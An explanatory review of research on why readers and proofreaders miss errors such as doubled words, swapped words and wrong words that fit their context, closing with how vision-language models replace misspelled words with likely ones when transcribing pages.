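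Predicting the exact next word would also be a poor strategy for most text. In *Limits on lexical prediction during reading* (2016), Steven Luke and Kiel Christianson collected cloze responses (guesses at the next word) for every word in 55 passages, and found that only about 5% of content words were highly predictable. For most words, some other word was a more common guess. Readers who committed to the most likely word would therefore often be wrong, and should slow down when they reached the real one. Luke and Christianson found no such slowdown in their eye-tracking data. Readers got through a word more easily when a different word was strongly expected, presumably because the two tended to be related. The kind of word (a plural noun, say) was often predictable even when the word itself was not.

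These results fit Adrian Staub's view, described in *Co-Registered Eye-Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context*, that readers activate a range of candidate words in advance, each to a different degree. On this view, "hall", "wing" and "entrance" are all partly activated after "the north". A wrong word that fits the context will usually be one of the candidates, so a checker can read past it as easily as the right one. If readers predicted only "hall", a mistaken "wing" might startle them.

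### Why likely words get less scrutiny

Readers have to start planning their next eye movement before they can finish identifying the current word. Slattery and Yates estimate that this planning takes about 125 to 150 milliseconds, so in a 200-millisecond fixation it has to begin within the first 50 to 75 milliseconds.

E-Z Reader, a widely used computer model of eye movements, deals with this by splitting word recognition into two stages. The first is a familiarity check, which ends when the reader has not yet recognised the word but is likely to do so very soon. At that point the eyes begin to plan their next move. When the reader has fully recognised the word, attention shifts to the one after it. If that word passes its own familiarity check before the planned jump is past cancelling, the eyes skip it. An expected word passes sooner, so readers look at it more briefly or skip it, but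 it still needs some support from the print. (SWIFT, a rival model, has readers process several words at once. It too allows them to skip a word they have not fully identified.)

On this account, readers gather less evidence about a word they expect, but they still need some. A reader who expects "hall" after "the north" should usually notice "wing", because its letters are so different, but might miss "hail" on a quick look, because it shares three of its four letters with "hall". Skipping can account for only some of the misses. Readers look directly at most words, expected or not, and still sometimes report no error when a word is missing or repeated.

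## Why do readers miss errors they have looked straight at?

Readers easily miss a doubled "the", and the obvious explanation is that their eyes skip one of the two. Staub, Dodge and Cohen tested that explanation in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading* (2019) by tracking the eyes of 51 students. They wrote 36 sentences in four versions each, and every student read nine sentences in each version. After clearing each sentence from the screen, students answered the question "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" Another 72 sentences contained no errors and were followed by comprehension questions, which encouraged the students to read for meaning.

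| Version | Example | Share of readings in which students reported an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Amanda jumped off the swing | 3.1% |
| Doubled "the" | Amanda jumped off the the swing | 45.8% |
| Missing "the" | Amanda jumped off swing | 67.5% |
| Doubled noun | Amanda jumped off the swing swing | 90.2% |

Skipping explained only some of the missed errors. Students looked directly at both copies of "the" in about a fifth of the readings, and even then noticed the error only 66% of the time. When they looked at just one copy, they noticed it about 40% of the time. When a noun such as "swing" was doubled, they noticed the error about 90% of the time, whether they had looked at one copy or both. The students also knew that some sentences would contain errors, so people reading normally may notice even fewer.

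Readers also miss errors when they read aloud or slowly. Huang and Staub describe a 2017 experiment in which people reading sentences aloud dropped a copy of a doubled "the" more than 30% of the time, but dropped a copy of a doubled "one" less than 5% of the time. They also report a small exploratory study in which 17 children aged seven and eight read the sentences from the 2019 experiment. The children read very slowly and often looked at both copies of "the". They reported an error in 18% of the sentences with a doubled "the", about the same rate as in correct sentences.

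### Misses that leave no trace

Readers also overlook words in the wrong order. In 2018 Jonathan Mirault, Joshua Snell and Jonathan Grainger asked people to judge quickly whether five-word French sentences were grammatical. Some had two neighbouring words swapped, as in "The white was cat big". People got 12% to 16% of these wrong, compared with about 3% for sentences such as "The white was cat slowly", which no single swap would make grammatical. Huang and Staub then ran two eye-tracking experiments in English, again mixing comprehension questions with the question about errors, and their readers missed about 14% of the swaps.

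When those readers noticed a swap, their eye movements were clearly disturbed at the second of the two words, where the sentence stopped being grammatical. When they missed it, none of six measures, such as how long they looked at the words and how often they went back, differed reliably from those for a correct sentence. Huang and Staub found the same for missed cases of "the the". *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading* (Staub, McMurray and Wickett, 2024) extended the finding to other short words. *Spanish Readers Skip Articles Regardless of Gender and Number Agreement* summarises the 2024 results: readers often missed a doubled or missing "of" or "to", and when they missed one, their eyes moved on as usual.

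The most recent experiments of this kind, reported in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (Staub, Wolf and Dillon, 2026), used ungrammatical sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication", where the verb should be "is". Seventy-seven students reported an error in only 21.7% of these sentences, and in 8.5% of the correct versions. Most of them knew the rule. When the experimenters gave 28 of the students one such sentence on paper and asked whether it was grammatical, 20 said no and explained why.

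When students noticed the wrong verb while reading, they spent about three quarters of a second longer on the sentence than when they missed it. When they missed it, they spent no longer on the sentence than on a correct one. They still slowed down by about 20 to 30 milliseconds around the verb, but its surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable it was in context, was enough to account for that. The verb's surprisal, estimated with a language model, averaged 5.6 bits in the faulty sentences and 2.5 bits in the correct ones.

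In a second experiment, Staub and his co-authors added 20 blatant errors, such as "The driveway were slick". Students now caught 35.5% of the subtle errors, but they also reported errors in 12.5% of the correct sentences. The averages give a d′ of about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second, so students were poor at telling subtle errors from correct sentences in both. Staub and his colleagues found no reliable sign that students were better at this in the second experiment, and they attribute the higher detection rate to a lower threshold for calling a sentence wrong. If people who check transcriptions behave the same way, they will be more suspicious of the rest of a text when a few words are garbled than when it looks clean.

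### Noisy-channel inference

Why would a reader look at an error, know the rule it breaks and still not notice? Edward Gibson, Leon Bergen and Steven Piantadosi suggested an answer in 2013. They proposed that readers treat a sentence as a message that may have picked up errors on the way, whether from the writer or from their own eyes. The reader infers the intended message by weighing what they saw against what somebody was likely to mean. This is noisy-channel inference. It applies to whole sentences the rule that Bayesian models of word recognition apply to single words:

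P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

The first factor on the right is how likely someone was to mean that sentence. The second is how likely that sentence was to end up as the one the reader saw.

Huang and Staub describe the main evidence. People who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often answered questions as if a "to" were missing and the daughter had received the candle. They were less willing to ignore the "to" in "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", presumably because it is easier to drop a word than to add one. They also made fewer corrections when many of the other sentences in the experiment were implausible, as the first factor predicts, since an odd sentence is more likely to be intentional among many other odd ones. But the experimenters asked questions such as "Did the daughter receive something?", and people who said yes may just have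 been guessing what the experimenters wanted to hear.

Staub and colleagues' 2019 paper applies this reasoning to doubled words. Readers often identify "the" from the corner of the eye but look at it anyway, either because a jump meant to clear the word fell short or because they recognised it too late to cancel a jump to it. They therefore often process a single "the" twice, and they learn to discount the impression that there are two. This rarely happens with a longer, less common noun. Similarly, a reader who finds no "the" where the grammar needs one may assume that their eyes skipped it.

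An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that:

- one "the" in 10,000 appears twice in print
- a reader registers a single "the" as two once in 1,000 times
- a reader registers a real double 90% of the time

In a million places where "the" belongs, there are 100 real doubles, and the reader registers 90 of them. In the remaining 999,900 places there is a single "the", and the reader wrongly registers about 1,000 of these as doubles. When this reader has the impression of a doubled "the", the probability that it is really on the page is

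90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Suppose the reader falsely registers a noun as doubled only once in 100,000 times and everything else is the same. Then there are about 10 false doubles in a million, and the probability that a perceived double is real is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. So it makes sense for this reader to ignore the impression of "the the" and trust the impression of "swing swing".

The answer also depends on what the reader expects. If they have often seen the software double the word and now think one "the" in 100 appears twice, the same impression of "the the" is right about 90% of the time.

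The same calculation works for a wrong word. In the surprisal example, "hall" had a probability of 1/2 after "the north", and "hail" had a probability of 1/1,024. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reader sees a printed "hail" correctly 95% of the time and mistakes "hall" for "hail" once in 200 times. An impression of "hail" is then right only about 27% of the time, so the printed word is more likely to be "hall". A second, independent look that also gave "hail" would raise this to about 99%, but the reader needs some reason to look again.

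Readers seem to know where to look for an error once a sentence stops making sense. Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026), in *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors*, gave 200 people sentences such as "The boy licked the big round ball into the net". Nothing seems wrong until "ball", and then the simplest repair is to change "licked" to "kicked". The display blurred all the text except a small area around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed where people were reading. After the surprising ending, they tended to go back to "licked" rather than reread the whole sentence. They also went back when the wrong word looked nothing like the right one, as in "The boy read the big round ball into the net". Clark and colleagues estimate that this tendency was stronger when the two words looked alike, although their estimates for the two cases overlap.

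Even so, people often did not report the lookalikes. After each sentence they chose "Sentence was OK", "I noticed an error" or "Not sure". Among the faulty sentences, they reported errors most often in those with nonwords such as "kjcked" and least often in those with a real word that resembled the right one. This supports the view that people catch garbled words more easily than wrong ones, at least in single sentences where the wrong word clashes with the context. Some of the difference may arise because people noticed the odd word but accepted the sentence, since a boy could in principle lick a ball into a net. The experiment did not test wrong words that fit the context.

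Other results fit the theory less well. Gibson and colleagues argue that readers should correct for missing words more readily than for extra ones, but the students in the 2019 experiment noticed a missing "the" more often than a doubled one. The theory also implies that readers should overlook swapped words more often when the correct sentence is likely. But Huang and Staub report in *Readers do not strongly rely on full-context information* that the context of the whole sentence had little influence on how often readers corrected swapped words. They suggest that readers may rely on how often a few neighbouring words occur together. If so, readers are making a much cruder calculation than applying Bayes' rule to a whole sentence.

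Perception probably plays a part too. In *Eye-movements during reading and noisy-channel inference making*, Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2024) gave readers implausible sentences that would make sense if a "to" had been left out or added by mistake. Whether readers mentally corrected a sentence was related to where in it their eyes had landed. Older adults made these corrections more often than younger ones, possibly because they see less well and have more experience of language. Experienced checkers could also be more likely to correct a text in their heads, because they know what it ought to say. But the study didn't test checkers, and experience of proofreading may well have the opposite effect.

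### Do readers process several words at once?

Mirault, Snell and Grainger give a different explanation for why readers miss swapped words. They propose that readers process several words at once and do not tie each word firmly to a place on the line. In "The white was cat big", a reader may recognise "cat" before "was" and, using their knowledge of sentence structure, quickly put "cat" first. The reader therefore never perceives the wrong order.

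One of Huang and Staub's objections is that if readers processed neighbouring words together, a rare word to the right should make them spend longer on the current word, and most carefully controlled experiments find no such effect. Snell and his colleagues reply that readers may keep a mental map of the sentence, which stops information about one word from leaking into another. Alex White and others tested the idea more directly by flashing two words so briefly that reading even one was hard. People did much worse when they had to attend to both words than when they attended to one, and their scores matched those expected if they could process only one word on each trial.

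Parallel processing also does not explain why readers overlook "the the" but notice "swing swing", and it is hard to see how it would make anyone overlook a missing word.

Researchers have since tested whether readers miss a swap only when they can see several words at once. In 2022 Liu and colleagues showed Chinese sentences one word at a time, for a quarter of a second each, so that readers could not process two words together. Readers still accepted 11% of the sentences with a swap, against 3% of other ungrammatical sentences. When the whole sentence was on the screen, they accepted 31% and 7%. Experiments in English later found the same pattern, even when people could reject a sentence as soon as it went wrong. Readers can therefore miss a swap without processing words in parallel. Parallel processing may still contribute, because the effect was larger when the whole sentence was visible,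 but that difference could have other causes. For instance, a reader who can glimpse the next word may recognise it before they have finished fitting the current one into the sentence.

### When does the correction happen?

Eye trackers detect no hesitation when readers miss an error. This finding does not fit easily with noisy-channel inference as Gibson and colleagues describe it, in which a reader first perceives the faulty sentence and then corrects it. One would expect such a reader to hesitate at least briefly.

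Huang and Staub's solution uses a later version of E-Z Reader, the model in which readers start planning their next eye movement before they fully recognise a word. This version adds a stage in which the reader fits each recognised word into the sentence. That stage usually runs in the background and disrupts eye movements only if it fails. Huang and Staub propose that readers sometimes hold two words briefly before fitting either into the sentence. With "The boy on sat the school bus", a reader who has recognised both "on" and "sat" can immediately fit them in as "sat on", so the stage doesn't fail and the reader's eyes move on as usual.

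This repair is plausible, but Huang and Staub designed it to explain why readers don't hesitate at errors they miss, so the same eye-movement data can't also test it. Staub, Wolf and Dillon say they cannot tell whether an unnoticed error causes no difficulty or causes difficulty that doesn't show in eye movements. They also don't know whether readers pause because they have become aware of an error, or whether something else causes both the pause and the awareness. Recordings of brain activity might help. Huang and Staub recommend analysing the trials in which readers missed the error, because an earlier brain-recording study of swapped words kept only those in which readers caught it.

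On either view, at least for errors of this kind, a manager who used an eye tracker to judge how carefully somebody had checked a transcription could see that the checker had looked at the faulty words, but probably not that they had missed the fault.

### Wandering attention

Readers sometimes reach the end of a page without taking it in, and a checker on page 200 surely misses some errors that way. In 2012 Daniel Schad and colleagues tested this by planting errors in stories and tracking readers' eyes. Before readers missed an error, the time they spent on each word depended less than usual on how common the word was, which suggests they were already paying less attention to the words. But according to Huang and Staub, the planted errors were glaring. One sentence read "On all classmates, he congratulates his birthdays and the teachers", an error that probably only an inattentive reader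 would miss.

Inattention is a much weaker explanation for the other misses. The students in the 2019 experiment read single sentences, knew that a comprehension question would follow each one, and answered about 93% of the questions correctly. When readers missed a doubled "the" or a swap, their eyes moved as they did through correct sentences, and they weren't reading unusually fast.

Differences between readers give a little support to the idea that inattention helps cause missed errors. Slower readers caught somewhat more swaps (a correlation of 0.34). In the two experiments on agreement errors, students who did better on the comprehension questions also caught more errors, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.48, but reading speed mattered in only one of the two. The children who missed nearly every doubled "the" also read slowly, so slower reading does not always help. A checker's attention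 has much more time to drift over a long transcription than in a half-hour experiment, so inattention probably matters more at work than in the laboratory. It does not explain every missed error, because even a checker whose attention never drifted would miss some.

### Wrong names that people fail to question

All these errors leave a sentence that breaks a rule or reads strangely, but readers can also accept a grammatical, natural-sounding sentence that contradicts something they know. In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. The participants read the questions aloud, so they cannot have skipped the name.

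Readers tend to miss a wrong name only when it resembles the right one in meaning. Herre van Oostendorp and Sjaak de Mul found in 1990 that when a question about Noah's ark named the wrong man, Moses fooled more people than Adam, who has less in common with Noah. Hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Napoleon.

In 1991, Reder and Kusbit told people not to answer distorted questions but to point out the distortion, and people still missed many of them. No doubt people sometimes notice a mistake and politely answer the question they think was meant, which would be a conscious kind of noisy-channel inference, but that doesn't seem to explain these misses. Reder and Kusbit concluded that people retrieve the right fact but compare the question with it only loosely, so they accept a name that matches in most respects.

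Fernanda Ferreira and others use a broader term for this, "good-enough" comprehension. On their view, people often build only as much of a sentence's meaning as the task requires. A well-known example is "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed". Grammatically, Anna dressed herself, but many readers who work out that the baby spat up still say afterwards that Anna dressed the baby. Clark and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kiel Christianson and others in which people often misunderstood sentences of this type and rereading did not improve their comprehension.

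The Moses illusion is the closest laboratory parallel to a checker missing a wrong word that fits the context, despite knowing enough to catch it. The caretaker who knows when the north hall opens could let "6 May" pass if he notices only that the chairs are coming in early May. Likewise, a clerk who has met the denturist in the Canadian inquiry report could read "dentist" and move on, because the two words are close in meaning. Both examples are conjecture, since Erickson and Mattson asked trivia questions and didn't ask anyone to check a document.

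## Which errors do proofreaders miss most often?

Unlike the people who answered the Moses question, participants in a proofreading experiment know that their job is to find errors. The experimenter planted the errors and can count how many each participant misses. Most such experiments have found that people miss more wrong words than garbled ones. But nearly all the wrong words in these experiments clash with their context, which gives the reader something to notice.

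### Garbled words and wrong words

In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) reported two experiments that differed mainly in the kind of error. Each tested a separate group of 48 people aged 18 to 25. Participants first read 90 correct sentences for meaning, without knowing that they would proofread later. They then proofread 90 more, 30 of which contained an error, and after each one answered "Was there a spelling error?" If they answered wrongly, the word "INCORRECT!" appeared for three seconds.

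The experimenters made the errors by swapping two letters. In the first experiment the swap produced a nonword, such as "trcak" for "track". In the second it produced a real word that didn't fit the sentence, such as "trial" for "trail". Each group knew which kind of error to expect.

| | Looking for nonwords | Looking for clashing words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors caught | 89% | 81% |
| Correct sentences passed as correct | 98% | 96–97% |
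| d′ | 3.05 | 2.53 |
| Speed when reading for meaning | 327 words per minute | 304 words per minute |
| Speed when proofreading | 299 words per minute | 226 words per minute |
| Time on the error before first leaving it | 375 ms | 330 ms |
| Total time on the error, with any return visits | 513 ms | 710 ms |

Proofreaders missed 11% of the nonwords and 19% of the clashing words. They rarely flagged a correct sentence in either experiment. The lower d′ for clashing words means they were worse at telling these words from correct ones, not just less willing to flag them.

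The eight-point gap is smaller than the common belief about reviewers suggests, and these people caught four out of five clashing words. But they saw one short sentence at a time, a third of the sentences contained an error, and they learned at once when they had made a mistake. Someone checking a 300-page transcription has none of these advantages and will probably miss more errors of both kinds.

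The viewing times suggest that people often spot a nonword on the first look but need a second look to find a clashing word. Participants went back to 46% of the clashing words and 28% of the nonwords. A checker who hurries and never rereads should therefore miss more clashing words than nonwords, but Schotter and colleagues did not test this, and their participants could take as long as they liked.

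Earlier studies reviewed by Schotter and colleagues, including Daneman and Stainton (1993), also found wrong words harder to detect. How often people catch an error can also vary a good deal within the same class. People notice a misspelling more often in a rare word ("sleat" for "sleet") than in a common one ("grean" for "green"). They miss a wrong word more often when it sounds like the right one, so "mail" in place of "male" is harder to catch than "mile".

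### What each search demands

Schotter and colleagues explain the difference by dividing reading into five processes. Three identify a word by deciding whether the string is a word, working out exactly which letters it contains, and retrieving its meaning. The other two combine the meanings of the words in the sentence and check whether each word belongs there.

A reader can reject "trcak" just by noticing that it isn't a word, but to reject "trial" in a sentence about marathon training, they have to read the letters correctly, recall the word's meaning, and recognize that it doesn't fit. They will miss the error if they misread the word as "trail" or don't consider whether it makes sense there.

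On this account, readers put more effort into whichever processes their task needs, and this extra effort should show even in sentences without errors. Schotter and colleagues tested this with pairs of sentences such as "The skilled gardener went outside to pull up the weeds along the driveway" and the same sentence with "roses" instead of "weeds". Both words made sense, but when another group of people guessed the word, an average of 64% gave the expected one and fewer than 1% gave the other.

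Participants reading for meaning spent about 20 milliseconds longer in total on the unexpected word. That gap was nearly the same when they looked for nonwords (17 milliseconds), but it grew to 75 milliseconds when they looked for wrong words. If proofreaders simply read everything more carefully, the gap should have grown in both experiments. Word frequency, however, mattered more in both kinds of proofreading than in ordinary reading, presumably because readers can confirm a common word such as "metal" faster than a rarer one such as "alloy".

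The larger gap between "weeds" and "roses" appeared in total viewing time but not reliably on the first look. Schotter and colleagues suggest that readers waited to see the rest of the sentence before judging an odd word. For example, "The marathon runners trained on the trial" would make sense if the next word were "course".

In the same experiment, looking for wrong words added 84 milliseconds to the time spent on an expected word and 138 milliseconds to the time spent on an unexpected one. Giving more extra time to unexpected words is a good way to catch words that clash with their context, since those are usually unexpected, but a bad way to catch a likely word that the software has put in place of an unlikely one. If the page said "roses" and the transcription said "weeds", a proofreader would probably look at the error for less time than they would have looked at the correct word. This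 is an inference, because the experiment measured the effect only on correct words.

### Misspellings in expected words

Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, tested whether people overlook errors in words they expect. They rewrote the Wikipedia article on Al Gore as a 14-page passage with 40 misspellings, 10 repeated words and 10 missing words. Each misspelling changed one vowel but kept the pronunciation the same, as in "systim". In one version of the passage, the misspelled word followed a phrase that made it likely ("the solar systim"), and in another it followed one that did not ("the cosmos systim"). Students marked the errors with a red pen, knowing they would have to answer questions about the content.

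The 71 students in the main analysis caught about 86% of the misspellings in less predictable words and about 80% of those in predictable ones. In Harris and Perfetti's example, 90.9% noticed "systim" after "cosmos" and 86.7% noticed it after "solar". With about 18 readers for each version, that difference is less than one person, so the evidence for the effect is the average over all the words. Students caught the smallest share of errors, 76.6%, when a predictable word had the wrong vowel in an unstressed syllable.

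Harris and Perfetti repeated the experiment with different instructions. In one version, they told 52 students to find as many errors as possible and not to worry about understanding the passage. These students caught 83.5% of the misspellings, almost the same as the 83.1% in the first experiment, so reading for sense as well had not made students miss more errors. In the other version, they told 49 students that the study was about comprehension and asked them to circle any typos they happened to notice. These students caught 71%. Both groups again found fewer errors in predictable words, but the effect varied more from word to word than in the first experiment.

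These results fit with Schotter and colleagues' viewing times. Even when people were looking only for nonwords, they spent slightly less time on expected words, though the gap was no larger than in ordinary reading. Harris and Perfetti planted only misspellings, which a reader can reject without considering the sentence. If expectation makes readers miss some of those, it should make them miss more of the errors that are real words.

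The students did much worse on repeated and missing words. In the first experiment they found 48% of the repeated words and 52% of the missing ones, although the instructions had described both kinds of error. The result for repeated words is close to that of a 2019 experiment by Staub and his co-authors, in which students reading single sentences reported 46% of the doubled instances of "the".

### Errors that contradict the passage

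A wrong word can fit the words around it but contradict the rest of the passage. Shafto (2015) included errors of this kind in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*. Twenty-four people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 proofread four passages of about 350 words, with seven minutes for each. Every passage contained eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning.

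Shafto made the errors of meaning by replacing one word with another, such as "sun" with "moon", or by swapping two words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers". In a passage about a mountain, icy masses move downwards "because of this snow that is never building up". The phrase is grammatical, and snow that never builds up is easy to imagine. To catch the error, the reader has to notice that such snow can't explain why the ice moves.

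In two of the passages, participants had to find the errors themselves. In the other two, bold italics marked the errors, and participants only had to correct them.

| Kind of error | Found and corrected, unmarked | Corrected when marked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | 76% | about 92% |
| Grammar | 63% | about 82% |
| Meaning | 39% | about 76% |

People found and corrected only about half as many errors of meaning as spelling errors. They mostly had trouble noticing the errors of meaning, since they could correct about three quarters once they knew where to look. The text also had 24 errors in 350 words, far more than most transcriptions contain, and people who have just found several errors have good reason to expect more. The 39% might well be lower in a text with fewer errors.

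Most of Shafto's errors of meaning count as clashing word errors here, since the passage contradicts them. They are harder to catch than "trial" for "trail" because the contradiction may be several words or a sentence away. In earlier work that Shafto cites, which separates errors in the same way, background noise made people worse at finding errors that depend on the context but did not affect how well they found errors within a single word. A noisy office is therefore a poor place to check for errors that depend on the context.

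### Errors that readers are used to

Misspellings are not always easy to find. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, gave 211 Danish high school students two texts with 100 errors of the sort that people really make when they write Danish. The students had to skim each text in at most seven minutes, underline any errors they noticed and avoid going back. They found 54% of the errors overall:

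- 71% of word-order errors, equivalent to writing "at 2 o'clock he arrives" where Danish requires "at 2 o'clock arrives he"
- 59% of wrong verb forms
- 55% of articles and adjectives with the wrong gender
- 33% of misspellings, such as "siste" for "sidste" (last), which has a silent d

Søby and colleagues warn that these rates aren't directly comparable, because the errors also differed in other ways, such as where they came in the sentence. Still, a third is a low detection rate for misspellings, and two features of the errors may help to explain it. Some of the misspelled words sounded exactly like the correct ones, and spelling errors are also common. In 71 exam essays by Danish students, the researchers counted 1,099 spelling errors and only 10 word-order errors of the type they tested. They suggest that a mistake people see all the time no longer surprises them. In most conditions, students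 found the more common grammar errors less often than the rarer ones, but the more common ones also tended to sound like the correct form, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

The students were not ignorant of the rules. They averaged 16.76 out of 17 on a grammar quiz afterwards.

Words garbled by an OCR engine don't usually look like human spelling mistakes. For example, "cbairs" is unpronounceable, and no Danish or English speaker would write it. It should stand out far more than "siste", and probably more than the misspellings in most proofreading experiments. If so, these experiments understate how much easier it is to catch OCR garbling than a wrong word.

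### Errors that the copy does not reveal

Experimenters normally plant errors that a careful reader could recognise, unlike "6 May" in the letter about the chairs, which nobody could identify as an error from the copy alone.

Of the errors in these experiments, Shafto's come closest to fitting word errors. People caught only 39% of them, even though the passage contained the evidence. For a true fitting word error, the detection rate should depend almost entirely on what the proofreader already knows.

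Suppose a transcription contains 100 errors: 50 nonwords, 30 words that clash with their context and 20 words that fit it. A proofreader working without the source would catch the nonwords and clashing words at the rates Schotter and colleagues measured, but would have no information showing that the fitting words are errors.

| | Before proofreading | Missed | Left afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
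| Nonword errors | 50 | 11% | 5.5 |
| Clashing word errors | 30 | 19% | 5.7 |
| Fitting word errors | 20 | 100% | 20 |

The proofreader has removed more than two thirds of the errors, and the text reads much better. But fitting errors now make up nearly two thirds of those left, up from a fifth before proofreading. Anyone who judges the transcription by how it reads will think it has almost no errors, because the 20 remaining fitting errors don't disturb the reader.

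### Does it help to know the text?

Experiments only partly support the common belief that familiar text is harder to proofread. In 1983 Levy found that people with limited time to proofread detected more spelling errors in passages they already knew. The follow-up experiments in *Proofreading familiar text* confirmed that people found errors both faster and more accurately in familiar passages. The researchers concluded that familiarity made reading more efficient without making people skip any visual or semantic work. Shafto cites evidence that familiarity also helps people detect errors that depend on context.

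Harris and Perfetti report a later study that found the opposite, with people catching fewer errors as the text became more familiar. Its researchers suspected that the results differed because of the materials, since they had used sentences taken out of the essays, whereas Levy had people proofread whole essays.

How people come to know a text may also affect how many errors they miss. In other experiments that Harris and Perfetti describe, people noticed more misspellings in a passage if they had earlier typed it out, but not if they had used its information to write their own essay. People attend to the letters when they type and to the content when they compose. This suggests that writing a document does little to help a person notice its misspellings when proofreading.

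Someone checking a transcript may know the subject without having seen the text before. That knowledge could help them notice a wrong word that fits the context, but it also makes the text more predictable, and predictability made misspellings harder to see in Harris and Perfetti's experiments. The familiarity studies don't settle which effect is stronger, because they mostly counted spelling errors.

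### Who makes a good proofreader?

Vocabulary is the most consistent predictor in these studies. In Harris and Perfetti's first experiment, students with larger vocabularies caught more misspellings (a correlation of 0.42) and raised fewer false alarms. Vocabulary predicted this better than spelling skill did. Shafto found a similar correlation of 0.46 between vocabulary and overall accuracy, after allowing for age, but no reliable link between accuracy and the hours people spent reading or writing each day. The Danish students who said they were more annoyed by language errors found slightly more of them.

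In Shafto's study, older adults did as well as younger ones on spelling but worse on grammar and meaning, despite having larger vocabularies. Overall, they found and corrected 53% of the errors, against 66% for the younger group. But *Metacognition and proofreading* (2019) found no difference between age groups in how many errors they detected. Shafto's younger participants were probably Oxford undergraduates, and some of the passages came from psychology textbooks, which may have given that group an advantage.

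The 2019 study also found that both age groups were overconfident about their performance. A checker's feeling that no errors remain in a transcription is therefore weak evidence that it is correct.

### Does the usual advice work?

Writing guides often recommend changing the font to make the text look new. In *Reading Aloud Improves Proofreading (but Using Sans Forgetica Font Does Not)*, Cushing and Bodner tested Sans Forgetica, a font designed to be hard to read, and found that it did not help. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, reviewed the research on how the look of a text affects proofreading and found limited evidence that the font matters. They found better support for larger characters, up to a point, and for wider line spacing. Few studies had tested proofreading directly, so they relied heavily on research into how easily people read, and they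 call their recommendations tentative.

They also note that people don't necessarily proofread better in the font they prefer. The Learning Scientists' *When Revising, Read Out Loud* (2022), a post on Cushing and Bodner's study, similarly notes that people can't always trust their feeling about which study or revision method is working.

Printing or enlarging the text can help only if the proofreader was having trouble seeing the letters. It might expose "hail" in place of "hall", but not a wrong date such as "6 May".

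Reading backwards, one word at a time, removes the context. By Schotter and colleagues' account, people should then still be able to judge whether a string is a word, but not whether it fits. Reading backwards may therefore help them catch misspellings of expected words, because a reader who sees "systim" before "solar" has no reason to expect "system". But it should make "trial" for "trail" almost impossible to catch, and a spell-checker already finds most nonwords. It looks like bad advice for a transcription in which most errors are real words, though this is a deduction from their account, not a test of the method.

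Mouthaan and Vitello also suggest allowing more time, dividing the text into shorter sections and sending it to several proofreaders. If two people each missed 19% of the clashing words, and their misses were unrelated, only about 4% of the words would be missed by both. In practice the figure would be higher, because some errors are hard for everybody.

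## What errors do vision-language models leave for the reviewer?

A proofreader who works without the source misses nearly every wrong word that fits its context, so the accuracy of the corrected text depends on how many of these errors the software made. Vision-language models are prone to them because of how they choose words.

### How a model arrives at a likely word

At each step, a VLM gives every token it could write next a probability that depends on the image and the text so far, and it usually writes the most probable one. Karamolegkou and colleagues measured the image's contribution by running models on the same text with and without the page:

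image gain = log P(token | image, text so far) − log P(token | text so far)

With logarithms to base 2, the gain comes in bits, like surprisal. In the earlier example, the words "Please deliver forty chairs to the north" put "hall" nine bits ahead of "hail". Suppose that the typist made a slip and the page really has "hail". On a sharp scan, the image might favour "hail" by 15 bits, so "hail" wins by 6 bits, or 64 to 1. On a smudged scan, the image might favour it by only 4 bits. Now "hall" is ahead by 5 bits, or 32 to 1, and the model writes "hall". (The figures for the scans are invented.)

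Vision-language models trade off evidence against context, as human readers do according to noisy-channel accounts of reading. This makes the models' errors harder for a reviewer to catch. If the context leads a model to write "hall" by mistake, it also leads the reviewer to expect "hall", and people spend less time on words they expect.

Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, separately varied how legible a word was and what surrounded it. They generated 781 pictures in which a sign or label had a misspelt word and the surroundings suggested the usual spelling, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin, and asked 15 models to read the word. On clear pictures, the models gave the usual spelling between 8% and 59% of the time, averaging 26%. Blurring the word raised the rate for all 15 models, from 19% to 40% for GPT-5.5. Painting everything around the word grey lowered the rate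 for all four models tested this way, from 30% to 11% for GPT-5.2. The models also tended to give the usual spelling more often when it was more probable as a piece of language. These rates won't carry over to ordinary documents, which seldom show a picture of the thing that a misspelt word names.

### How far a model resembles a human reader

Besides sharing the trade-off, vision-language models seem to resemble human readers in needing some support from the print before they supply an expected word. In the experiments for *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee and colleagues altered one highlighted word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, to read it. The model answered with the original word 4.9% of the time when they scrambled its letters ("sdanartd" for "standard"), 6.0% of the time when they replaced letters with lookalikes, and never when they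 used random letters. Human readers skip an expected word only if the letters ahead look like it.

In its early and late layers, the model gave more attention weight to the altered word than it had given to the original. Attention weights set how much each part of the input contributes to a step. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration and still rewrites the word. This resembles the people who look straight at an error and report nothing, but the parallel is loose because attention weights are only a rough guide to what a network uses.

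If a person misreads "hail" on a page, the next reader may still read it correctly, because the page hasn't changed. A model's misreading goes into the copy, so the next reader won't see "hail" unless they open the scan.

People also tend to catch more errors on a second look, but extra processing doesn't reliably help a model. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-VL with and without written reasoning before the answer. At the two smaller sizes, the reasoning versions rewrote more misspellings (38% against 19%, and 44% against 28%), and at the largest size there was no difference. In one case, the reasoning text contained the printed "uher", then doubts about the spelling, and ended with "usher", while the version without reasoning answered "uher".

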